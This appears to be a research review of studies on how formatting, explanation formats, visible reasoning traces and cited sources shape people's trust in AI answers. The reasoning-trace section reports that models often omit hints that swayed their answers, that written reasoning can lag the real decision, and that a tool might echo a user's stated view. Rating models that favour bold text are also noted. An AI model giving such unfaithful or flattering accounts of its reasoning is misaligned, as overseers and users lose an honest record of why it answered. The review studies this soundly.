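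These corrections rely on observed votes, and models that format their answers well may also write better ones, so the statistics can't fully separate style from quality. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges a similar problem with emotional tone, which may be correlated with quality. A list of steps may also deserve its votes because it is easier to follow than a paragraph.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, in *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), found that human evaluators and AI models that rate answers are both strongly biased towards lists, links, bold text and emojis. In an example from the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, but switched to the other when the researchers put parts of it in bold. Developers use such ratings to train models, so a bias towards bold type can teach a model to use more of it even if its answers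 don't improve.

People may be less swayed by formatting than AI judges are. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges chose it almost every time. With only 60 human verdicts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 70%, a range that includes no preference. The gap between the two people and most of the AI judges is too wide to be explained by the small sample, but two people can't represent users in general. A company that tests its layouts on an AI judge instead of on users could badly overestimate how much people like formatting such as bullet points.

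None of these votes shows whether formatting makes people accept false answers. *Style Over Substance* (2025) provides more direct evidence, although it studied polished language rather than layout. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made the AI judges considerably better at assessing it, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors but cared more about style, their accuracy scores should have reflected them. More probably, many did not notice the errors, in which case plainer formatting alone would not help them much.

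## Are explanations trusted more as pictures or as words?

People don't reliably trust explanations more in one form than the other. When experimenters presented much the same information as a chart, a table or text, people's trust ratings were nearly equal. Other outcomes differ more between formats. People often say they prefer pictures, but in some experiments they understood text better. In one experiment, written explanations led doctors and medical students to rely too heavily on an AI that was sometimes wrong.

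### What an explanation can contain

Researchers usually sort explanations into visual and textual ones, but they don't agree on the labels. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that counts heatmaps as visual but puts charts of data in a separate "analytic" group, while experimenters often call both visual. These labels describe only an explanation's form, and its content can vary separately.

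Feature attribution, or feature importance, shows how much each input contributed to a model's output. Collaris, Liang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, give the example of house prices, where it can show why certain features raise or lower an estimate. A heatmap, or saliency map, does this for an image by colouring the regions that most influenced the output. A rule gives conditions under which a result holds, such as "decline if income is below £25,000 and debt is above £5,000". A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output.

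Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 52%, and the bank lends only at 60% or above. The average applicant scores 70%. This bar chart shows how many percentage points each factor moves her score away from that average:

| Factor | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | ■■■■■■■■■■■■ 12 | |
| Existing debt | ■■■■■■■■■ 9 | |
| Late payments | ■■■■■ 5 | |
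| Years in current job | | ■■■■■■ 6 |
| Savings | | ■■ 2 |

The bank could instead write: "We declined your application mainly because of your low income and existing debt."

The chart shows the size of each effect, so the applicant can see that her income hurt her application more than her debt did, that late payments also counted against her, and that her job and savings helped. But the chart doesn't show how much debt would have been acceptable. She also needs to know the 70% average and the 60% threshold to work out that she fell eight points short.

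The sentence is quicker to read and takes no skill with charts. However, it leaves out the late payments and everything in her favour, and it doesn't show how far she missed the threshold by. If the model had used something questionable, such as her postcode, a chart of all the factors would show it, but a sentence about the main reasons might not.

A designer could fill most of these gaps without switching between chart and text. The chart could print her recorded debt beside its bar, which would help her notice a wrong figure. The text could list all five effects, though it would then be longer.

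A counterfactual would tell her what to change. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, describe a common way to find one, which is to search for an altered application that makes this sum small:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far the two applications differ. A larger λ makes the search put more weight on reaching the wanted output and less on staying close to the real application. If each £1,000 of debt lowers the score by 1.6 points, the search might produce "If you had owed £3,000 instead of £8,000, we would have approved the loan." A higher income might have worked too, so what the applicant learns depends partly on how the designer defined d. The bank could also show this explanation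 as a line graph of her score at each level of debt.

### Trust in charts, rules and sentences

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats for explaining Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by testing some, modelling the results and choosing what to test next. The 213 participants adjusted settings on a simulated egg cooker, such as the egg's mass and the altitude, to produce a soft-boiled egg. They first cooked three eggs with only the AI's recommended settings, then three more with an explanation of which settings to change, given as a bar chart, a set of rules or sentences written by GPT-4. After each set of three, they filled in a trust questionnaire with six subscales, including how competent and how familiar the system seemed.

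| Format | Total trust without explanation | Total trust with explanation | Subscales that rose significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56.4 | 59.9 | 5 of 6 |
| Bar chart | 60.2 | 62.8 | 3 of 6 |
| Sentences | 59.3 | 60.9 | 1 of 6 |

Total trust rose significantly with all three formats. A direct test found no significant difference in trust between the formats, either in total or on any subscale. The last column seems to favour rules, but a rise can be significant in one group and fall just short in another even if the two rises are about the same size. The group that saw rules had the largest rise, but its trust was the lowest both before and after.

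Explanations may not have caused all of the increase. Participants always cooked the eggs without explanations first, so they had more practice by the second half. They also learned after each attempt how the egg had turned out. The share of eggs they cooked perfectly rose from 29% to 54%, so some of the added trust may have come from success. Because all the explanations were accurate, the experiment can't show whether any format would have helped people notice an inaccurate one.

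An older experiment with hotel recommendations also found little difference. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, showed 170 people the shares of positive and negative comments about each hotel. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.91 with text, 3.99 with a table and 3.97 with a bar chart. Letting people explore the explanation further made more difference, raising trust from 3.86 to 4.05. The format may have affected how much people explored. About half of those who saw a table or bar chart opened the reviewers' comments on a particular feature, compared with about 4% of those who saw text. These groups had fewer than 30 people each, so the percentages are rough.

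In two experiments, Le and colleagues explained how confident a model was using counterfactuals, shown in either a table of examples or a graph. Both formats raised trust compared with no explanation. People trusted the model more with the graph than with the table when the model predicted incomes, but not significantly more when it predicted which employees would leave a company.

Explanations do not always raise trust. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people an AI that helped them choose meals for managing diabetes. For each of 20 questions, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, then received one of six aids. The aids were written explanations, visual explanations that highlighted and labelled parts of the picture, the AI's confidence level, a request for the participant's own confidence, questions from the AI, and a chart comparing the AI's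 past performance with the participant's. Average trust fell in all six groups, although the fall was significant in only one. It fell by almost the same amount with written explanations (from 5.17 to 4.89) as with visual ones (from 5.33 to 5.06).

Participants in both groups nevertheless rated the system as significantly more reliable at the end. Perhaps they found it generally dependable but did not want to rely on the mistakes they had seen it make. With 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between text and pictures. It is also unclear which led to better decisions, because the paper credits the gain in accuracy to visual explanations in one place and to written ones in another.

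### Adding words to a picture

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether adding text helps people who already have a chart. They showed 128 participants seven explanations, including heatmaps and feature-attribution charts, once with and once without text that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about them. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

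The paired effect sizes were 0.47 for understanding and 0.39 for trust. A paired effect size is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 would mean that about 65% of people trusted the predictions more with the text than without it. Gains were similar in an earlier test with 63 people, which used text from the older model GPT-4o.

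People whose understanding rating rose more also tended to raise their trust rating, and this link statistically accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. As Truss and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that understanding caused the trust, because they did not vary understanding separately. Participants gave both ratings after the same page, with one question for each, so someone who simply liked the text could have raised both.

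The text also contained information that the charts lacked. The researchers had told the model to describe how the explanation helps users and to mention any improvements in accuracy. Beside a heatmap of a circuit board, for example, the model wrote that such heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but a chart could have displayed the same figures. Of the seven examples, the circuit board also had the largest rise in understanding, at 0.53 points. Participants made no decisions in this experiment, so it can't show whether they would also have trusted wrong predictions more.

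### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Preference, understanding and better decisions are separate outcomes, and an explanation format that improves one may not improve the others. For example, a loan applicant might prefer an explanation shown as a bar chart, misread it, and still make a sensible decision about whether to apply again.

In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) recommended a book to each of 66 people and explained the choice in three ways: a sentence, a network linking books that had readers in common, and a chart showing how much each feature contributed to the recommendation, calculated with the popular SHAP method. The network was the favourite, with 29 people ranking it first and 24 second. But participants scored significantly higher on a measure of objective understanding with the sentence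 than with the network. How well they felt they understood the recommendation did not differ significantly between the three.

The measure of objective understanding favoured the sentence. Participants rated their agreement with statements about why the system had recommended the book, including one that it was chosen because it was similar to their earlier books. The sentence stated this reason outright, whereas readers of the network had to infer it from colours and links. The result is good evidence that a sentence conveys a simple reason clearly, but it doesn't show that readers could predict what the system would recommend to someone else.

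An earlier study, *Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021), found a similar split between preference and performance. According to Delarue and colleagues, lay users in that study performed better with text than with visual explanations, although users tended to prefer the visual ones.

Le and colleagues used a harder test of understanding, in which participants had to predict which of three cases the model would be most confident about. Counterfactuals improved their scores. Scores did not differ significantly between tables and graphs, but the two formats led to different mistakes. In the experiment on employees, assuming a steady trend where there was none led to 39 wrong answers in the table group and 21 in the graph group. Some people with tables also looked for the nearest example instead of the trend. One picked an employee with a daily pay rate of 247 because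 that was closest to an example at 400, even though the model was more confident at lower rates. People with graphs were better at seeing trends but were often unwilling to extend them beyond the graph's range.

Explanations can help only if people read them, and many hardly do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Some also saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. Compared with seeing the suggestion alone, people took about 1.9 times as long to make their final decision with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. Even so, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases.

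The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed it. This figure exaggerates how little people read, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the answer everyone had already given. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but people are therefore least likely to read an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

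### Deciding with the explanation

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged whether an AI had correctly identified a problem on a chest X-ray. All had training in reading X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

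Written explanations led to significant overreliance, perhaps partly because even a wrong diagnosis came with a professional-sounding argument. The AI chose a diagnosis first and then wrote an explanation to fit it, in language learned from real radiology reports. Adding a heatmap reduced the overreliance, and the combination was the most useful of the three types of explanation. A doctor with both can check whether the text describes the region that the heatmap highlights, but the experiment did not test whether participants did this.

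The effect also depended on the quality of the explanation. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each one was, separately from whether the diagnosis was right. Explanations helped participants when good ones came with right diagnoses and poor ones with wrong diagnoses. In the opposite cases they did harm, because a poor explanation made people doubt a right diagnosis and a good one made them accept a wrong diagnosis. A good explanation can accompany a wrong diagnosis if, for example, the text correctly describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. The quality of an explanation therefore helps users judge a diagnosis only if the AI explains its right answers better than its wrong ones.

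Written explanations had a related effect in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. They made people more willing to accept the AI's verdicts but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong verdicts without an explanation and 37.7% with one, but the difference was not significant. Their decisions still improved overall, because the AI was usually right and they followed it more often.

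Pictures can help experts make decisions when they point to something the expert can check. Truss and colleagues took their circuit-board heatmaps from an earlier experiment, in which factory inspectors found 93% of defects with heatmaps and 82% without. The inspectors could look at the highlighted part and see whether it was faulty. A loan applicant can't check a bar labelled "income" this way, because it describes how the model works, which she can't inspect.

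Explanations that seem clear can also make decisions worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, examples of similar cases seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but they also led people to give up correct answers. Neither these examples nor feature-based explanations improved people's reliance compared with the AI's advice alone.

### Why the results conflict

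Some of the disagreement arises because these studies use "expert" in two senses. The experts in Delarue and colleagues' study knew about AI, while the factory inspectors knew about circuit boards. Knowing about AI helps someone read a feature-attribution chart, but they need to know the subject to notice that the chart's reasons are bad. A radiologist who has never heard of SHAP may therefore catch an error that an AI researcher misses.

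Even knowledge of AI does not have a consistent effect. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, people who seldom used tools for explaining AI gained the most from added text, which makes sense if the others could already read the charts. But in the experiment by Delarue and colleagues, only the experts understood the sentence significantly better than the network. The researchers suggest that experts already have their own ideas of how a recommender works, which a detailed network is more likely to contradict than a vague sentence. That is a guess, and the experiment included only 11 non-experts, so a similar difference among them could easily have gone undetected.

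How people make decisions may also matter. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler found signs that people who decide quickly and by intuition were more satisfied with bar charts than with text, but the result was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The task also affects which form works best. A heatmap suits a fault that has a location, and a graph suits a trend. Words are better for exceptions and for reasons that depend on each other, which are hard to show in a bar chart. Tasks also differ in how quickly people find out whether an explanation was useful. The egg cooker gave feedback after every attempt, so participants could test the explanation themselves, while a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not learn of the mistake for weeks.

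The most serious problem is that many comparisons change the content along with the form. Kayser and colleagues' written explanations could mention a problem's size, severity and certainty, while their heatmaps showed only where the AI had looked. Charts also differ in content. Collaris and colleagues note that the more advanced SHAP charts convey more than a plain bar chart, such as how the separate contributions add up to the prediction, but may be harder to read as a result. Making the content exactly equal may be impossible, since a bar's length shows a precise amount that a short sentence would usually leave out.

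One way round this is to vary content and form separately. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance, counterfactuals that name a single value, counterfactuals that give a range, and no explanation. Participants saw the explanations as sentences, tables or pictures, so that differences between kinds of content would not simply reflect differences in form. Compared with no explanation, only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved participants' understanding of the model and the trust they demonstrated in it. Telling the loan applicant that any debt up to £3,000 would have been acceptable might therefore help her more than turning the bar chart into a sentence.

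## Does showing an AI's reasoning help people judge its answers?

Showing an AI's reasoning can help people catch mistakes if they can check the steps and try to do so. Otherwise, people tend to agree with the AI more when they see its reasoning, and the evidence conflicts on whether they also get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect may also depend on whether people see the full reasoning or a summary. The largest AI companies now show an edited summary or no reasoning.

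### What users see

Developers train models to write a reasoning trace before answering because working in steps makes answers more accurate. They did not design the trace as an explanation for readers, and it can be very long. OpenAI tells developers that its models may produce tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before answering. Much of a trace can be repetition. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-R1 how many clips someone sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. About 65% of the steps in its trace were for checking and refining the answer.

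DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few models whose maker shows the whole reasoning trace. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also showed it, but according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the Claude 4 models returned a summary instead. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw text and that a different model writes the summary. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning partly to prevent misuse. Its newest models leave out even the summary unless a developer asks for it. Leaving it out lets the answer start sooner. OpenAI doesn't give developers the raw text either. What users see also depends on the app.

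Suppose the insurance clerk asks her tool whether a policy covers a burst pipe in an empty house, and it answers "Not covered". These invented examples show what might come before the answer:

| Display | What the clerk sees first |
|---|---|
| Full trace | "The policy covers burst pipes. Wait, the house stood empty for 40 days. Is the limit 30 days or 60? Probably 30." |
| Summary | "Checked the cover for burst pipes and the limit for empty houses." |
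| Hidden | A spinning icon |

Only the full trace would let her see that the answer rests on a guess about the limit.

### Does the text show how the model reached its answer?

A trace can leave out things that influenced the model's answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it. If the clerk says she thinks the pipe isn't covered, her comment may lead the tool to give the same answer, while its trace mentions only the policy.

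*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models for omissions like this by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Depending on the model, 39.7% to 89.9% of traces acknowledged the hint. In earlier tests by other researchers, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. This is a reason to show traces, since people who see only the answer are much less likely to find out about the hint.

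A model may also reach its answer well before its reasoning trace does. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of two large models from their internal activity. On easy questions that mostly required recall, they could predict the answer long before it was evident from the written reasoning. On difficult science questions, the reasoning seemed genuine. Changes of direction, such as correcting an earlier step, appeared almost only in responses where the internal activity also shifted sharply. A "wait" in a trace may therefore indicate real uncertainty, and a summary that omits it loses that information.

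A reasoning trace can be useful even if it's a poor record of what the model did. If every step in a proof is valid, the conclusion holds however the model found it. The main reason to show reasoning is therefore to help users catch errors. This works only if a mistake is visible in the trace and users read the trace, notice the mistake and change their decision.

### When users know something the AI doesn't

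*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use their own knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning. Its 752 participants acted as hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. They first judged each candidate alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other two. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

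One group saw a spinning icon and then the recommendation. The other groups also saw reasoning, either as one paragraph or as a longer version with three lines of argument.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the extra rating | Agreement with it | Gain in accuracy from having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

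Agreement was higher with reasoning in both halves, although the rise from 88.7% to 90.0% was not quite statistically significant. Longer reasoning did not raise agreement more than brief reasoning did, even though length alone can make a text more persuasive.

All three groups became more accurate once they had the personality rating, but those who saw reasoning improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led participants to rely less on what they knew. However, the difference in improvement was only two or three points, and part of it may be because those who saw reasoning started out slightly more accurate. In the first half, participants didn't have the personality rating and were less accurate than the AI, so those who followed the AI more often because of its reasoning did slightly better.

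The text that participants read was also tidier than a real trace. The researchers had a model rewrite the original reasoning as three reasons for the decision, worded as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they told the model to avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide". The experiment therefore shows the effect of a one-sided case for a decision, and a trace that included the model's doubts might have had a different effect.

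The reasoning could mislead participants by leaving out personality fit, even if every statement in it was true. Participants had to remember personality fit themselves while reading a fluent argument about education and experience.

### Noticing a flawed step

People are generally bad at spotting what an argument leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether something in it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers either kept the reasoning sound or introduced one kind of flaw. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

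| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants' trust was more closely related to their agreement with the verdict than to the soundness of the reasoning. Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement, which accounts for about 67% of the variation in trust, and −0.45 with reporting an error, which accounts for about 20%. This doesn't prove that agreement produced the trust, particularly as participants answered the questions about trust and agreement one after the other. Average trust was also about a point lower when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail.

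When the reasoning was flawed, participants who reported an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average. Those who missed the error rated it at 3.12, almost the same as participants who had read sound reasoning. People who already distrusted the AI may have looked harder for errors. Still, the gap suggests that users trust the system less when they notice flaws, and that showing the reasoning fails to help mainly when users miss those flaws.

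Missing steps are a particular concern because they were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unedited reasoning from six models. Some of these gaps are harmless because any reader would fill in the missing step. Participants reported errors less often when the wording was confident (40.5% of the time) than when it was neutral (47.0%), though average trust was 2.70 in both cases. These percentages appear to include responses to sound reasoning, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections.

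### Right and wrong answers to hard problems

Exam problems have an answer key, unlike moral verdicts, so they are a better test of whether reasoning helps people accept the right answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of 125 high-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems, half of which were answered wrongly, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers chose problems that these participants would struggle to solve but knew enough to discuss.

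Each participant saw one of five displays. For the one-sided argument, another model made a case for the answer after it was given, whether or not the answer was right. The two-sided version gave arguments for and against the answer. The last column shows discernment.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
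| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgement. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw the two-sided argument did.

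The experiment provides only weak evidence that traces help and that two-sided arguments are better. Only 25 people saw each display, so each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements and could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. The main text reports no significance tests.

Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the AI 83.0% of the time and the raw trace only 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. Confusing traces may have helped by warning participants that an answer could be wrong, and a well-written argument would have removed that warning. Alternatively, participants may have rated a trace unhelpful because they already doubted the answer.

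A model can generate an argument for almost any answer, so an answer that comes with an argument is no more likely to be right. As with the chest X-rays, the quality of the argument helps users only if the model's arguments are weaker for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Traces that are easier to read

Designers could reorganise long traces if they are hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries and after-the-fact explanations as easier to follow than DeepSeek-R1's raw traces. Felder and colleagues built two interactive visualisations that kept the full text. One divided the trace into expandable blocks, such as the first solution and the later checks, and the other placed these phases on a timeline. Eighteen people used both visualisations and the raw text, with a different problem for each format.

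The visualisations made the traces easier to understand. Participants' summaries of the model's strategy had a median quality score of 1.5 with either visualisation and 1.0 with raw text, on a scale from 0 to 2. Participants also found the tasks easier with the visualisations, and all but one preferred a visualisation to raw text.

Their judgements of the answers did not improve. Seventeen of the 18 judged the answer correctly with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. They had almost no room to improve, because the problems, like the one about the clips, were easy enough to solve by hand. The study shows that people can understand a trace better, but not whether this would help them catch a mistake in a harder problem.

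### When people do catch errors

The clearest success came when people knew the subject and had to look for mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 university students checked AI-written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained an error. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with three interactive formats, which colour-coded the quantities and let students move through the steps.

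A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so those percentages are weak evidence that students could judge the solutions. But students also had to identify the faulty step, which is much harder to guess. They found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and between 79.3% and 85.2% with the interactive formats.

Adding structure to an AI's reasoning doesn't always help people find its errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats on arithmetic, logic and factual questions. With ordinary step-by-step text, participants found the planted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported one in 7.7% of sound traces. When the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, although slightly more people preferred this format. Each format received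 only about 25 judgements on traces with errors and 25 on sound traces, so the difference in false alarms is about three judgements.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Zhou and colleagues displayed the same steps in different ways, while Lim and colleagues used different prompts, which changed the wording and detail of the reasoning. Designers can probably make checking easier by highlighting the quantities in a solution, but asking the model for more elaborate reasoning may give users more chances to make mistakes.

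A trace should help most when following a solution is easier than finding one, as is often the case in mathematics. People who already know the answer don't need the trace. Among exam participants who said they knew the answer, 80.0% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. Among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, 46.7% were correct with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. These results fit the explanation, but the first group was probably very small because the problems were so hard. Reasoning is less useful for judging a hiring decision, where every step can be reasonable and the deciding fact can still be missing.

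Zhou, Lim and their colleagues also told participants to look for errors, which few people do when they use an AI for everyday work. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment often barely looked at much shorter explanations. The clerk is unlikely to read thousands of words about a burst pipe. A link to the clause on empty houses might serve her better, because she could check the limit in a few seconds.

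## How do merged answers and citations affect trust?

People who get one merged answer instead of a list of links decide faster but are more likely to accept a mistake. Links to sources slightly raise trust in an answer, although few people open them. In the largest experiment on this, replacing one valid link with a broken or irrelevant one made no clear difference to trust.

### What changes when one answer replaces a list

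A merged answer saves readers the work of opening several pages and combining the information, but it can also hide disagreement. If three pages recommend one dose of a drug and two recommend another, someone with a list of links may notice the conflict, while a merged answer may give only the first dose. A merged answer can also make sources less visible, because it may identify them only by a small number at the end of a sentence, while a list shows each publisher's name.

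Combining sources can introduce errors that none of them contain. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, collected answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above many of its search results. One answer gave 19 to 26 as the recommended age range for a tetanus booster, but a reader would have had to open the cited page to see that it gave a much wider range.

These summaries are now common. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share that produced an AI answer in the United States rose from 42% to 67%. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found AI answers for only 13.7% of trending queries in spring 2026, but for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions. The overall figures probably differ because one sample contained more questions.

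Readers seldom open the cited sources. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits. Aral and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures showing that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. These figures describe everyday searches, so they don't prove that the summaries caused the difference. A low click rate doesn't prove trust either, since someone looking up a film's running time may not care enough to check. But it does mean most readers judge an answer without opening its sources.

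The ordinary results further down the page are a poor substitute, because they often come from different websites. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews did not appear in the first page of results. They rated the cited sites as more credible than the first-page results, whereas Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cited more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did. Both findings may be right, because the two studies used different queries in different years.

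### Faster decisions and missed errors

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, ran an early experiment on how people handle errors in AI answers. They asked 90 people to choose the better vehicle in each of five pairs of sport utility vehicles. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that gave written answers. The AI was usually right about the first four pairs. On the fifth, it tended to give one vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

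| | Search engine | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The 47% understates how much people relied on the AI. The AI's answer to the fifth question depended on how they phrased it, and those who chose correctly had received correct figures. Those who received a wrong figure followed it without asking about it again. Many had pasted the whole task into a single query. All 11 people who made four or more searches got correct figures and chose correctly. Participants in both groups rated the results as about equally reliable, so the AI's users were apparently unaware of the error.

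Whether the AI helps overall therefore depends on how often it errs. Compared with people using a search engine, its users did 3 percentage points better on easy choices and 46 points worse on the hard one. They would do worse overall if more than about 6% of choices were like the hard one. This threshold is rough because the 3-point gain was not statistically significant.

The AI tool in this experiment did not search the web or show links to sources. A product that cites its sources might do better if people use them. Newer models also make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but that affects how often people encounter errors more than how they respond to them. The version published two years later, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), also reports faster work and warns of overreliance.

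Later comparisons have found smaller benefits. In the *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search* (2026), Kevin Schott describes an experiment in which people used a social science search engine with and without a summary of the top five results. The summary seemed to reduce mental effort and frustration for some of them, and they made slightly fewer clicks. The overall effects were mixed, however, and some participants found the summary redundant. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues in which people found Google's AI Overviews useful, but the summaries did not reduce their mental workload.

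People may also trust a written answer more than a list of search results. In *Trusting the Search*, by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), 21 people looked up health questions with both Google and ChatGPT, and they trusted ChatGPT significantly more. They did so even though this version of ChatGPT could not browse the web, so they could not trace its answers to particular pages. However, the sample was small, and the two products differed in wording, layout and manner as well as in the use of links.

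### Ten answers to one question

A single AI answer can hide disagreement between sources, as well as the fact that the AI might answer the same question differently another time. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI answers on 14,212 queries. The AI answers changed more than the ordinary results did, both between runs of the same query and after small edits to it.

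In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman tested how showing the variation in a model's answers affects trust. They gave 19 people one question each and had everyone try three versions: a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers side by side, and ten answers with similar passages marked in colour. Participants rated workload, trust and how human the AI seemed. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant, but with 19 people only large ones would have been.

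The interviews suggest that ten answers might not help because both similar and varied answers could raise trust. Several participants took agreement between the answers as a sign that the answers were right. One took the differences as a sign of knowledge, reasoning that more answers meant more facts.

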